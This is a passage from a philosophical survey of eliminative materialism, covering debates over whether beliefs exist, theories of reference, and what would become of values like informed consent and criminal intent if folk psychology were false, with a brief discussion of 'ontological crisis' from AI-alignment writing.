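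Philosophers called mental fictionalists deny that people think of beliefs as real inner states. As Ramsey explains it, Adam Toon's version treats attributing a belief as a kind of make-believe, closer to calling an athlete "on fire" than to diagnosing demonic possession. No scientific discovery could refute such a remark, because nobody meant it literally. Ramsey objects that people do not seem to be pretending. A defence lawyer would sound absurd if she argued that her client could not have acted on the alleged beliefs because beliefs aren't real and never cause behaviour. He also doubts that anyone could pretend without having mental states, though Toon tries to explain pretending as a social practice governed by norms. The lawyer example seems to me enough to show that fictionalism is wrong about what most people mean.

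### Inner causes or patterns of conduct

Fodor and Churchland disagreed about whether there are beliefs, but both assumed that people think of them as inner causes. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, says that neither offered a new argument for this assumption. Fodor stipulated it, and Churchland relied on Davidson. Curry finds that psychologists who make the same assumption also tend to cite Davidson and provide no evidence of their own.

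Curry prefers Ryle's view that people think of beliefs as patterns of living. His example is a niece who believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. She tells her mother about everything important, feels safe with her and expects her to be forgiving. When the girl freely confesses to doing something wrong, her belief explains the confession because confessing fits this pattern. Her uncle can understand her without assuming anything about the processes in her head.

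Curry takes a distinction between two senses of "cause" from the philosopher Ned Hall. One event can depend on another, in that the first would not have happened without the second, or one event can produce another, by helping to generate it. Ryle could accept that the girl's confession depended on her belief, and that she would have kept quiet if she had doubted her mother's love. He denied that people think of the belief as part of a hidden mechanism that produced the confession. If he was right, neuroscientists could discover that the brain has no such part without refuting what her uncle says about her.

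Davidson agreed with Ryle that such explanations place an action in a larger pattern, but he thought they must also point to something that caused the action. Strictly speaking, he took this cause to be an event associated with the belief, such as noticing or remembering something, rather than the belief itself, which he regarded as a disposition. In Anna's case, the cause might be her noticing the knock.

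Alice's trip to the office shows why someone might side with Davidson. Her desires to send e-mail and to see her assistant both fit the pattern of her life, yet people think she may have acted on only one of them. A follower of Ryle can answer that the pattern includes more than the trip. If Alice ignored her computer and was annoyed to find her assistant out, most people would conclude that she had gone to see him or her. But Davidson could treat this conduct as evidence of which desire she acted on, whereas Ryle's follower has to say that acting on a desire consists only of facts like these. People's ordinary judgments about Alice do not obviously favour either view.

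Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis fits Ryle's view fairly well. "Little Red Riding Hood" contains nothing about mechanisms, and a child could learn from such stories to give reasons without forming an opinion about what happens inside people's heads.

People use talk of belief to describe one another as well as to apply norms. If saying that someone believes something meant only that she ought to think and act in certain ways, no discovery about her could refute it. Suppose, though, that a woman knows that the library closes on public holidays and that today is one, yet sets out for the library with her books. She ought to have concluded that it would be closed, but her husband explains her trip by saying that this did not occur to her. He is saying that she lacked a belief that the norms required her to have, so he cannot just be stating the norms.

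A purely normative account also has to say which norms matter. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, points out that people follow many different standards when they attribute beliefs. Philosophers who hold that norms determine what someone believes must therefore either give up that idea or accept that the relevant norms vary with context.

If belief attributions describe patterns of conduct, evidence can still refute them, but only evidence about conduct. The shoppers who preferred the garments on the right and denied that position had influenced them were wrong about what their preference depended on. Psychologists discovered this without examining anyone's brain. If people were this wrong about most of what they did, most of the reasons they gave would be false even on Ryle's view.

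### Craft and ideology

People can be good at understanding one another and still be wrong about how they do it. Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, calls folk psychology a craft and the theory of it "the ideology about the craft". He thinks the ideology could easily be false. He compares the craft with people's everyday grasp of physics, including their quick and reliable expectations about liquids.

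Drinking through a straw illustrates the difference. Most people do it well, and many would say that they pull the drink up by sucking. In fact, they lower the pressure inside the straw, and the air pressing on the drink in the glass pushes it up the straw. Their explanation is wrong, but they still get their drink, and learning the truth gives them no reason to doubt that straws exist.

The idea that beliefs are inner causes could be a mistake of this kind. Curry quotes Hutto as accepting that many people think of mental states as mechanical causes. Hutto suspects they do not get this idea from paying close attention to how they use mental concepts. It may come from a general picture of the world as a mechanism. If so, discovering that there are no such inner causes would refute the picture, but it would not make it wrong to say that Red Riding Hood took the basket because she wanted to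 help her grandmother.

In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry connects Dennett's contrast with Krzysztof Posłajko's distinction between what people think they mean by "belief" and how they actually use the word. Posłajko holds that people think of beliefs as deep causes of behaviour but also use the word in a less demanding way, so that many of their attributions are true. For example, when Alicja says that Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup, she may be right even if their brains have nothing relevant in common.

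Posłajko concludes that such beliefs exist but that there is no good reason to call them real, meaning that they are probably not natural kinds with causal powers of their own. Curry thinks they are real because people like Alicja use them to predict and influence their friends. Jan and Lena still have their beliefs on both views, so this dispute is much less alarming than the one Churchland started.

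*Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* suggests why people sound as though they believe in separate inner causes. On this account, people understand one another holistically, without depending on words. To talk about this understanding, they have to divide it into separate beliefs, and philosophers then mistake these verbal shortcuts for claims about what is in the head. The philosopher Annemarie Kalis similarly argues that ordinary people "are doing fine", and that the trouble may lie with philosophers who treat mental states as causes.

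The need to communicate may well explain why people talk about beliefs one at a time, but they may still mean what they say. A witness to a car crash also has to divide what she saw into separate sentences, and each can still be false.

Dennett's contrast protects less of everyday practice than the example of the straw suggests. Drinking does not involve saying anything, but much of the craft of understanding people consists of making claims about them, as jurors do when they decide that a man fired because he feared for his life. People can keep practising the craft even if the general statements they would make about minds, if a philosopher asked, are false, but it would be much harder to continue if most of their particular claims were false.

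### What a simulation takes as its input

Simulationists can defend the existence of beliefs better than Gordon and Goldman first did. As Stich and Nichols describe simulation, the simulator feeds pretend beliefs and desires into a system that normally works on her real ones. A student who predicts Mr. Tees's behaviour this way must have beliefs and desires herself, and so must Tees if his mind works like hers. Simulation theory, as people usually describe it, therefore implies that beliefs exist.

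This defence works only if simulation is correctly described as working on beliefs and desires. An eliminativist can agree that people predict one another with their own decision-making systems, but deny that these systems work on beliefs and desires. Ramsey imagines that the inputs are states of some other kind, which people mistakenly think of as beliefs and desires. He admits this is speculative, but if it were true, the predictions could be just as accurate. Similarly, an engineer who tests a model plane in a wind tunnel can get the right result even if he is badly wrong about what air is. Barker may be right that the principles implicit in simulation could not be radically mistaken, but people could still misdescribe the states those principles apply to.

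The comparison with the engineer is imperfect, because he can use the wind tunnel without describing the air, whereas the student has to choose what to imagine by its content. She imagines that the plane left five minutes ago, and would expect a different reaction if it had left thirty minutes ago. Choosing inputs by content leads to many correct predictions, which would be surprising if the states that guide people's decisions had nothing to do with such contents. This is some evidence that beliefs exist, but it comes from the success of everyday prediction, which theory-theorists can also cite.

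Gordon's version of simulation relies less on beliefs, because his simulator mostly thinks about the facts of the other person's situation. *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?* argues that this supports the eliminativists' claim that propositional attitudes are not fundamental to human thought. But Gordon's theory still requires people to imagine, pretend and see one thing as another, and these activities are also directed at things. An eliminativist could therefore use the theory to argue against the importance of beliefs, but not to eliminate the mind altogether.

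The table lists what each account leaves open to refutation. The evidence favours a mixture of methods, so more than one row probably applies to most people.

| Account of everyday understanding | What could still be false | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-theory, with a theory stored as claims | The stored claims and the platitudes they imply | Behaviour has causes quite unlike beliefs and desires |
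| Theory-theory, with only instructions, or a network or model that matches no set of sentences | The platitudes, and anything the instructions presuppose | The same discovery, though it would not make the mechanism itself false |
| Simulation theory | The platitudes, and the description of the inputs as beliefs and desires | Decisions depend on states that lack the contents people give them |
| Narrative practice, if reasons are inner causes | Explanations of particular actions | Nothing like the stated reason helped to produce the action |
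| Narrative practice, if reasons describe patterns of conduct | Claims about what an action depended on and how it fits the person's other conduct | The person would have acted the same way without the reason, or the supposed pattern is absent |

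## Whether a false theory of mind would mean there are no beliefs

Even if scientists showed that much of what people think about beliefs is false, eliminativists would need a further step to conclude that there are no beliefs. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Stich remarked that eliminativists had put most of their effort into attacking common-sense psychology and were rarely explicit about this last step. He had long sympathized with them, but the more he tried to repair the step, the worse it looked to him.

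### Light, demons and consumption

In 1974 the philosopher Steven Savitt distinguished two kinds of theory change. A change is conservative if the things the old theory described still have a place in the new one, as light did when physicists replaced their old theory of it. A change is radical if people conclude that those things never existed, as physicians concluded about demons.

Whether people keep the old word is a separate question from whether it referred to anything real. Doctors no longer diagnose "consumption", but those who did were talking about a real disease, tuberculosis. Some early eliminativists were unclear about this distinction. In 1965 Richard Rorty seemed to hold both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that he could not consistently hold both, since if sensations are brain processes,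 sensations exist.

According to Tümkaya, Rorty and W. V. O. Quine saw the distinction but doubted that it mattered. Quine found no real difference between identifying pain with a state of the body and dropping pain in favour of that state. Rorty thought the contrast between the two kinds of change had more to do with people's psychological reactions than with the changes themselves.

This is hard to accept for demons, since nothing in modern medicine is similar enough to a demon to be identified with one. But light and demons are easy cases. Beliefs may fall somewhere in between, and then we need a way to tell which kind of change has taken place.

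### Lewis's test

Lewis's story of the detective, who gives the names X, Y and Z a meaning just by describing what their bearers did, suggests such a test. It has four steps:

1. Write all the platitudes about the mind as one long sentence. Besides mental words, it contains words that people understand independently, such as words for causes, stimuli and movements. Call it T(belief, desire, pain, ...).
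2. Replace each mental word with a variable. The result, T(x, y, z, ...), is like a form with blanks.
3. Add the claim that something fills the blanks: ∃x ∃y ∃z ... T(x, y, z, ...). Here ∃x means "there is an x such that". Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence, after F. P. Ramsey, who is not the William Ramsey of the network experiment.
4. Find out whether any states fill the blanks. If exactly one set of states does, then belief is whatever fills the first blank, desire is whatever fills the second, and so on.

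The Ramsey sentence contains no mental words, so a neuroscientist can investigate whether it is true without first deciding whether there are beliefs. Lewis held that if she finds brain states that fill the blanks, she must conclude that belief is one of them, because belief is by definition the state with a certain causal role and one of those brain states has that role. He thought physicists had learned in the same way that light is electromagnetic radiation.

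If nothing comes close to filling the blanks, the words name nothing. Lewis's example in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) was phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. He saw no sense in saying that phlogiston must be something, though we have no hope of finding out what. He also held that the words name nothing if two different sets of states fill the blanks equally well. "The moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing because Venus has none.

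Since a single sentence defines all the mental words, either all of them refer to something or none of them do. An eliminativist who wanted to use Lewis's method to drop beliefs but keep pain would need a separate theory of pain.

No one expects every platitude to be true. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, his listeners won't conclude that Y does not exist. Lewis therefore required only that some set of states come close enough to satisfying the platitudes, and closer than any other set. He thought this idea of closeness was easy to understand, but admitted that it is hard to analyse.

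### Three platitudes out of five

An invented case shows how much depends on what counts as near enough. Suppose that there are only five platitudes about belief:

- Beliefs combine with desires to cause actions.
- Perceiving that something is so usually causes a belief that it is so.
- Beliefs tend to produce further beliefs that follow from them.
- People can usually tell what they believe without observing their own behaviour.
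- Beliefs are separate, so that one can move a person to act while another stays idle.

Neuroscientists then discover what they call N-states. Perception causes N-states, and N-states cause further N-states. Together with whatever plays the role of desire, they also cause action. But people are bad at reporting their N-states, and the brain stores them all together, the way Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network stored its propositions. Three of the platitudes are true of N-states, but the ones about self-knowledge and separateness are false of them. Are N-states beliefs?

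Lewis's rule requires most of the platitudes to hold, and N-states satisfy three of the five. If three counts as most, N-states are beliefs, and people were wrong about two of their features. If "most" means at least four, N-states are not beliefs, and there are no beliefs.

The platitudes may also differ in importance. One could give each of them a weight and work out what share of the total weight belongs to those that hold:

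share = (combined weight of the platitudes that hold) ÷ (combined weight of all five)

The table gives the verdict on N-states for three ways of assigning weights.

| Weights | Share that holds | Are there beliefs, if more than half is enough? | Are there beliefs, if it takes 70 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3/5, or 60 per cent | Yes | No |
| Causing action counts four times as much as each of the others | 6/8, or 75 per cent | Yes | Yes |
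| Separateness counts four times as much as each of the others | 3/8, or about 38 per cent | No | No |

A platitude could even be compulsory. Lewis considered strictly requiring that people are never wrong about being in pain, but did not commit to it. If self-knowledge were compulsory for belief, N-states would not be beliefs, however well they fit the other platitudes.

The neuroscientists' findings are the same in every row, so further study of the brain would not show which row is right. Which one is right depends on what people mean by "belief". Dennett denied that folk psychology requires separate inner states, and Ramsey and his co-authors insisted that it does. They were in effect disagreeing about how much weight to give the fifth platitude.

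### Being wrong about something real

Lewis's method relies on a description theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever fits, or best fits, the description people associate with it. On a crude version of this theory, a few errors in the description are enough to leave a word without a referent. Every theory people now accept probably contains some mistakes, so nothing they believe in would exist, a result Stich called pan-eliminativism.

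Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a different account, the causal-historical theory. On this theory, someone introduces a word for a thing or kind of thing, and others learn it from her and pass it on. The word keeps referring to the same thing no matter how wrong later speakers are about it. Suppose the biblical story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about an ordinary man, and by coincidence somebody else really survived three days inside a fish. Most philosophers who consider the case think "Jonah" names the ordinary man, although the story is true of the other one.

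Lycan took the same view of belief. He thought the word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory and conclude that people had been wrong about beliefs, not that there were none. On this view, N-states could be beliefs even if only one of the five platitudes were true of them, as long as the word "belief" had the right causal connection to those states.

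This account counts too many things as existing. Stich, Ramsey and Garon objected that on Lycan's view we might as well say that phlogiston exists and is the gas we now call oxygen, and that earlier chemists were wrong about it in many ways. Similarly, "demon" might refer to Tourette's syndrome, since the syndrome led some people to use the word. A defender could add that a word's referent must be roughly the kind of thing speakers had in mind, but would then have to say how close the match must be, which brings back the problem of the threshold.

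### Stich's change of mind

In 1990 Stich and his co-authors thought that the right theory of reference lay somewhere between the crude description theory and Lycan's. A year later he had concluded that no theory was right for cases like this one. Philosophers test theories of reference against intuitions such as the one about Jonah, and Stich supposed that these intuitions come from a tacit theory that people use in everyday life. There is no reason to expect an everyday theory to cover such unusual cases.

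To show this, he suggested taking a theory you accept, imagining that its claims turn out to be false one after another, and asking at each step whether the theory's central term still refers to anything. He found that once the theory was seriously mistaken, most people often had no clear intuition either way. He admitted he did not have enough data to be sure. But if he is right, and folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists say, "There are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

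Stich also argued that the claim would be uninteresting even if it were true. Words can be matched with things in many ways, and he thought ordinary reference stands out only because intuition favours it. Under another scheme, which he called REFERENCE*, "believes that it is raining" might apply to many people. This argument is weaker, because a woman who wonders whether there is a demon in her attic is using "demon" with its ordinary reference, and it doesn't matter to her that the word would refer to her cat under some other scheme.

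Stich developed his doubts in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996). He later explained in *Replies to Critics* that in the book he had asked what a theory of reference is supposed to describe. If it describes people's tacit theory of reference, that theory might be like folk physics, which is wrong about the way many objects move. We would then need a science of reference to find out whether "belief" refers to anything, and no such science exists. Or the tacit theory might be like the grammar of a language, which speakers cannot be wrong about because it determines what is grammatical for them. Stich argued that even then the eliminativist could not rely on it.

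He came to think his original argument for this too long and obscure, and gave a simpler one in Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*. To get from a claim about the word "belief" to a claim about beliefs, both Lycan and the eliminativist need a principle such as this:

Something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it.

The principle sounds trivial, but each of them has also given an account of what reference is, and neither has shown that the principle holds on that account. Suppose someone proposes that a word refers only to things that fit everything people commonly say about them. Suppose also that people commonly say pigs sweat a lot. Pigs hardly sweat, so on this proposal "pig" refers to nothing, even though there are pigs. Likewise, proving that "belief" refers to nothing in this strict sense would not prove that there are no beliefs.

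We can partly answer Bishop and Stich by checking a theory of reference against settled cases. The theory should imply that pigs and light exist and that demons don't. But theories that agree on all these cases may still disagree about N-states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Stich that if conflicting intuitions were a reason to stop distinguishing words that refer from words that don't, philosophers would also have to stop distinguishing causes from non-causes and persons from non-persons. And nobody needs an agreed theory of reference to know that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. This is a good defence of the claim that beliefs could turn out not to exist. If scientists found that almost none of the platitudes were true of anything in people's heads or conduct, "belief" would refer to nothing either. But the objection does not help with cases like the N-states,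 where Stich may well be right that there is no answer.

### Intuitions that differ

Stich and three colleagues later raised another difficulty in *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009). They discuss a story that Kripke invented about the mathematician Kurt Gödel. In the story, all John believes about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem. But a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who claimed credit for it?

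The researchers had asked students in the United States and Hong Kong versions of this question. American students mostly gave Kripke's answer, that John is talking about the man who claimed the credit, as the causal-historical theory implies. Hong Kong students mostly gave the answer that fits a description theory. But in one version as many as 45 per cent of the Americans disagreed with Kripke, and in some versions over 30 per cent of the Hong Kong students agreed with him.

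If intuitions decide which theory of reference is right, and people's intuitions differ, perhaps "belief" refers in different ways for different speakers. One philosopher who says "Beliefs exist" and another who says "Beliefs do not exist" could then both be right without disagreeing, just as someone in New York who says it is noon doesn't disagree with someone in Paris who says it isn't. And since hardly anyone knows what intuitions they would have about every relevant case, nobody could tell whether two philosophers were disagreeing or talking past each other. Mallon and colleagues found this absurd. They also saw no point in choosing a theory of reference because it supports one's existing view of beliefs, since the theory would then give that view no independent support. They concluded that philosophers should stop inferring what exists from theories of reference.

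Their evidence supports their conclusion only indirectly, because the experiments tested names of people, not words like "belief", as Pinder (2017) notes in *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*. He also reports that researchers who revised the experiment to meet various criticisms got broadly the same results. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, argue that the Gödel story was never a good way to decide between the two theories. Machery, Mallon and colleagues reply that most such criticisms do not address their concerns. Their challenge does not depend on a difference between cultures, since disagreement among speakers of the same language would raise the same problem.

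Pinder answers that a philosopher can justify a theory of reference by explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better. An eliminativist might explicate "belief" by the laws of folk psychology and then argue that nothing satisfies them. This seems legitimate, but the conclusion applies to beliefs as the eliminativist has explicated them. Someone with a different purpose might have good reason to keep a less demanding concept, and N-states might satisfy it.

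### Weeds and emotions

Some philosophers who call themselves eliminativists make the more modest claim that a category is unfit for science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category because it groups unrelated plants and depends on what gardeners dislike.

Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that emotion is a category of this sort. He held that the word covers three kinds of state:

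- automatic reactions with an evolutionary basis, such as fear of a sudden threat
- states that depend more on thought, such as jealousy and shame
- states that are products of a culture

Griffiths thought the states we call emotions almost certainly depend on very different mechanisms, so psychologists should study them separately and stop looking for a science of emotion in general. Edouard Machery has made a similar case about concepts, since psychologists use the word for several different kinds of stored information. Neither argument implies that nobody is ever afraid or that nobody has the concept of a dog.

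Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, calls such proposals category dissolution and denies that they are a form of eliminativism. He finds it ironic that philosophers who warn against putting different things under one label have done so with "eliminativism". Tümkaya, who regards eliminativism as mainly a method, objects that hardly anyone would count as an eliminativist on Ramsey's definition. Whoever is right about the label, only the claim that there are no beliefs implies that Anna's neighbour is wrong to say she thought someone had knocked, since what he says can be true if "belief" is like "weed".

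Much of Stich's early case against belief supports only the weaker claim. His best-known example, based on a real patient, was Mrs. T, an elderly woman losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she would answer at once that he had been assassinated, but she could not say whether assassinated people die or whether she herself was dead. Stich thought that people would no longer ordinarily say she believed McKinley was assassinated, because too few of her beliefs resembled other people's. If attributing a belief depends on such comparisons, attributions are vague and vary with who makes them. Stich concluded in 1983 that scientific psychology should do without the concept of belief.

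This may be a good reason for scientists to avoid the concept, but it does not show that Mrs. T had no beliefs when she was well. Stich also lost confidence in the claim about science. By 1996 he thought it was an open question whether psychologists could build a successful science on states with contents. In *Replies to Critics* he went further and observed that successful research on judgment and child development is full of talk about beliefs and desires. He was not certain that these psychologists use "belief" in the same sense as everyone else. He suggested that Godfrey-Smith's account of models might explain how they succeed with such a vague notion, since scientists often use a model without settling exactly how it resembles its target.

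### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

C. D. Broad thought in 1925 that he had a quick proof that eliminativism is false. He argued that anyone who says people are mistaken about having mental states admits that people make mistaken judgments, and that a judgment is a mental state. Lynne Rudder Baker and others later raised similar objections. According to a common version, nobody can assert something without believing it, so an eliminativist who asserts that there are no beliefs must have at least one.

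Eliminativists reply that the statement that there are no beliefs is not contradictory, since it would be true of a world that contained only rocks. So the objection has to be that eliminativists refute the statement by making it, which depends on the principle that asserting something requires believing it. But that principle belongs to the conception of the mind that they reject. They expect scientists to explain assertion some other way, so a critic who relies on the principle assumes what she is trying to prove. Churchland parodied the objection by imagining a vitalist who argues that anyone who denies that living things contain a vital spirit refutes himself, since if he were right he would have no vital spirit and would be dead.

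The parody shows why the objection fails as a proof, but it also makes the eliminativist's position look better than it is. Biologists can now explain how an animal stays alive without a vital spirit, but nobody has yet explained how a person can assert something, defend it and take it back without anything like a belief. Until someone does, the fact that people make assertions is evidence against eliminativism, though eliminativism remains consistent.

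Paul Boghossian developed a more sophisticated objection in 1990. Some eliminativists argue that nothing in the head has content. Boghossian held that their arguments work equally well against the content of sentences. If sentences have no content, they cannot be true or false, but eliminativists say that sentences attributing beliefs are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian's objection assumes that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it would be true, which many eliminativists deny. They conceded that eliminativists would need another theory of meaning, and that the difficulty of producing one makes eliminativism implausible, but they denied that it makes eliminativism incoherent.

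Boghossian's objection is a serious problem for Rosenberg, who denies that brain states are about anything but still wants to say that historians' explanations are false. It does not affect the argument from neural networks, because Ramsey, Stich and Garon denied only that their network stored each proposition separately.

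## What would happen to values that refer to beliefs and desires

Some values would survive the discovery that there are no beliefs or desires. A city that cleans its drinking water prevents disease whether or not anyone wants anything. Other values are about propositional attitudes, and nobody can easily state them without mentioning what someone wants, believes or intends:

- Welfare: on one common theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.
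- Autonomy: respecting someone means letting her act on her own wants and decisions, even unwise ones.
- Informed consent: a patient consents to an operation only if she has true beliefs about what the surgeon will do and means to permit it.
- Honesty: a liar says what she believes to be false, in order to make someone else believe it.
- Blame: how much someone deserves for causing harm depends on whether he intended it, foresaw it or had no idea.

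Philosophers can restate some of these values without referring to beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks that welfare consists in pleasure would have less to revise, provided that pleasure exists even if desire doesn't. Lying is harder to restate. If one guide sends tourists the wrong way because he misread the map, and another does it for fun, both say something false, but only the second is lying, because of what he believes and intends.

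### Intention in criminal law

Blame has the most detailed rules. Courts distinguish murder from accident largely by the defendant's state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". The legal scholar Stephen Morse argued in *Inevitable Mens Rea* (2003) that requiring mens rea is inevitable and desirable as long as people see themselves as acting on intentions.

Morse (2008), in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology*, adds that laws guide people by giving them premises to reason from. A man who knows that he may not open his neighbour's letters can take this into account when one arrives by mistake. The law therefore treats people differently from mechanical forces. If a stronger man seizes your arm and forces it against someone's head, you have not hit anybody, because your intentions did not move your arm. If you kill a stranger because a gunman threatens to kill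 you otherwise, you have killed intentionally, though a court may excuse you because most people would find the threat very hard to resist.

Morse does not think determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, threatens these distinctions. Courts ask whether a defendant acted intentionally, whether he could reason and whether somebody forced him. People differ in these respects even if everything they do has a cause. But the No Action Thesis, Morse's name for the claim that people's mental states play no part in producing what they do, would threaten the law. On this view, an assassin's neurons make his finger pull the trigger, and his reasons are a story he constructs afterwards.

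The thesis is weaker than eliminativism, since people could have intentions that had no effect. The difference hardly matters for blame, because a court that punishes the assassin for acting on his intention to kill is mistaken whether the intention had no effect or never existed.

The best-known evidence for the thesis comes from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who had people move a finger at moments of their own choosing. Electrical activity in the brain's motor area began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and 350 to 400 milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move. Morse replies that the early activity may be an urge rather than a decision, as the philosopher Alfred Mele suggests, and that the person then decides to act on it. Libet's volunteers also had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas someone deciding whether to hurt another person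 always has a reason not to. These replies seem right, but Morse concludes only that responsibility is safe for now.

People might also give up blame without any refutation. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen imagine scanners that let everyone watch the neural events behind a crime. Morse thinks belief in responsibility would probably wither if people came to see behaviour this way, since nobody holds a brain morally responsible. But being able to predict an action does not show that the person had no reasons for it. Morse notes that people are predictably polite at professional meetings and are still responsible for how they behave.

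If the No Action Thesis were true, judges might still punish people to deter others, because penalties could change behaviour by some route other than reasoning. Such a policy would keep many present distinctions. For example, there would be no point in punishing people for tremors, because the threat of prison does not prevent them. But judges could no longer say that the assassin deserved his sentence. Morse objects that on this thesis nobody could decide which behaviour to punish. This resembles the objection that eliminativism refutes itself, and it has the same weakness, since a better theory might explain what judges do when they seem to decide.

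### Losing the object and losing the valuing

If nobody intends anything, the principle that people deserve blame only for what they intend has nothing to apply to. But valuing is also an attitude, or at least involves attitudes. A judge who cares about punishing only the guilty wants something and has beliefs about guilt. If there are no propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, the judge doesn't have this concern either.

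People can usually lose the object of a value without losing the valuing. A woman who makes offerings to a river god may learn that the god doesn't exist, but her devotion was real, and she still has other desires to guide what she does next. Eliminativism seems to threaten both the object and the valuing.

The loss of valuing might change less in practice than it sounds. Whatever moved the judge before the discovery could still move her afterward, just as people still had convulsions after physicians stopped believing in demons. Some valuing might also survive, because the argument concerns only propositional attitudes. A daughter's wish that her mother recover is one of these, but her love for her mother may not be. If it isn't, she could still love her mother even if the argument is right and no one has wishes.

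How much would be lost also depends on what makes things valuable. If suffering is bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it, it would still be bad in a world without attitudes such as beliefs and desires. But if things are good or bad only because people value them, nothing in that world would be good or bad.

### A patient who wanted treatment to stop

Suppose Ruth, who has a fatal lung disease, signs a statement that she does not want a ventilator if she loses consciousness. A month later she loses consciousness, and her doctor thinks he should do what she wanted. Few philosophers have connected the three accounts of everyday understanding with such duties, so we must infer what each account implies about the doctor's duty.

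If theory-theory is right, the doctor uses a theory to understand Ruth, and in that theory desires cause what people say and do. Suppose neuroscientists find that nothing like a desire led her to sign the statement. Then the doctor cannot do what she wanted, because she wanted nothing. He could still follow the statement, but he had treated it as evidence of what she wanted, so he would need another reason to follow it. One might be that patients are calmer when they know doctors follow such statements. If his theory is a loose model of the kind Godfrey-Smith describes, he can still use it to predict patients' behavior, but his duty to Ruth depends on the model being right about her.

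If desires turned out not to exist, simulation theory would leave a doctor with more guidance about a patient's wishes than theory-theory would. The daughter of a patient, Ruth, could imagine being her mother, decide against a ventilator, and conclude that Ruth would refuse it. Her conclusion might be correct even if the states that guide decisions turned out not to be desires. The doctor's duty could then become a duty to do what the patient would choose. An eliminativist may reject choosing along with wanting, but the daughter could reply that by "choice" she means whatever her mother's own decision-making produces.

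Ordinary mistakes threaten this duty more immediately than eliminativism does. The students who imagined owning a mug were wrong about the price they would ask for it minutes later. Ruth also had to imagine a situation she was not yet in, and she may have misjudged what she would want. If she did, we would have reason to doubt her statement but not that she had desires.

On the narrative account, the doctor understands Ruth's refusal because she has explained it to him. She watched her brother spend his last weeks on a ventilator, and she has always hated depending on people. If these reasons are meant to be inner causes, the neuroscientists' discovery would make her explanation false. If they describe a pattern in how she lived, the doctor can check them without a brain scan. He might find, for example, that she turned down help at home for years and gave the same answer whenever he asked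 about ventilators. If she had agreed to a ventilator every time a nurse worded the question differently, he would have reason to doubt that she wanted to refuse.

McGeer's view that people shape their minds by describing them suggests that commitments might also survive. Ruth's signature reported a wish and also gave other people the right to rely on her decision. Her doctor could honour that commitment without knowing what in her brain produced it. But an eliminativist can ask how anyone could make a commitment without intending to.

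### When the picture of the world changes

Ruth's doctor would have a value that did not fit his new picture of the world. Some writers on artificial intelligence call this an ontological crisis (an ontology is an account of what exists). *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. The robot's goals refer to everyday objects in its model of the world. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The new model is more accurate, but it has no coins in it, and the robot's program crashes.

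Wei Dai thinks people face a similar problem. Their everyday model divides the world into themselves, other people and mere matter, and it treats pain as a label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. People avoid the robot's fate by keeping the everyday model and using physics only for particular purposes. Wei Dai doubts this will always work, for instance if it becomes possible to copy or merge minds. Evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate values out of it, and nihilism might then be justified.

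Some forum commenters saw less of a problem. One said that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made it difficult to eat them. Another argued that values stated in everyday terms are already about the real world, because the world determines what people's everyday model contains. A third thought that learning something is not real is much harder to cope with than learning it is not fundamental. Apples are not fundamental, since they are made of smaller things, but they exist. The third reply is the most relevant to eliminativism, because eliminativists think that desires, like demons, do not exist.

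LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Wei Dai considers it a mild one, because someone who stops believing in God can leave the rest of her picture of the world largely unchanged. Giving up the idea that people have beliefs and desires would be more disruptive, since these are a large part of what we take a person to be.

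### Four responses

Ruth's doctor could respond to the discovery in four ways:

- He could drop the duty.
- He could redirect it to whatever does most of the work that people credited to desires.
- He could rebuild it in the terms of the new science, and perhaps change what it requires.
- He could keep it as a conditional duty to do what patients want if they want anything, and accept that it never applies.

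Dropping a value makes sense when it depended entirely on a mistake. People who learned that the sea could not be angry had no reason to keep making sacrifices to calm it. The doctor's duty does not seem to depend entirely on a mistake, because something in Ruth led her to refuse the ventilator, and she might have been distressed if he had ignored her refusal.

The Arbital entry *Rescuing the utility function* recommends redirection as the default. It says that a new theory of what things consist of should not normally change what people value. For example, people could still enjoy sunrises after astronomers discovered that the sun seems to rise because the earth moves. This is good advice when the thing people value survives in the new theory, but it is less helpful for deciding whether desires have survived.

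The doctor may not need to settle that question. Suppose that N-states, the imaginary brain states that fit only some platitudes about belief, have counterparts that fit only some platitudes about desire. Deciding whether the word "desire" refers to these counterparts would not settle whether the doctor should care about them. They might not be desires but still matter for the same reasons, for example because frustrating them makes people miserable. Or they might count as desires but lack whatever made desires worth respecting. So the existence of the mental states people used in stating a value may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that value to hold.

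### Redirecting a goal by calculation

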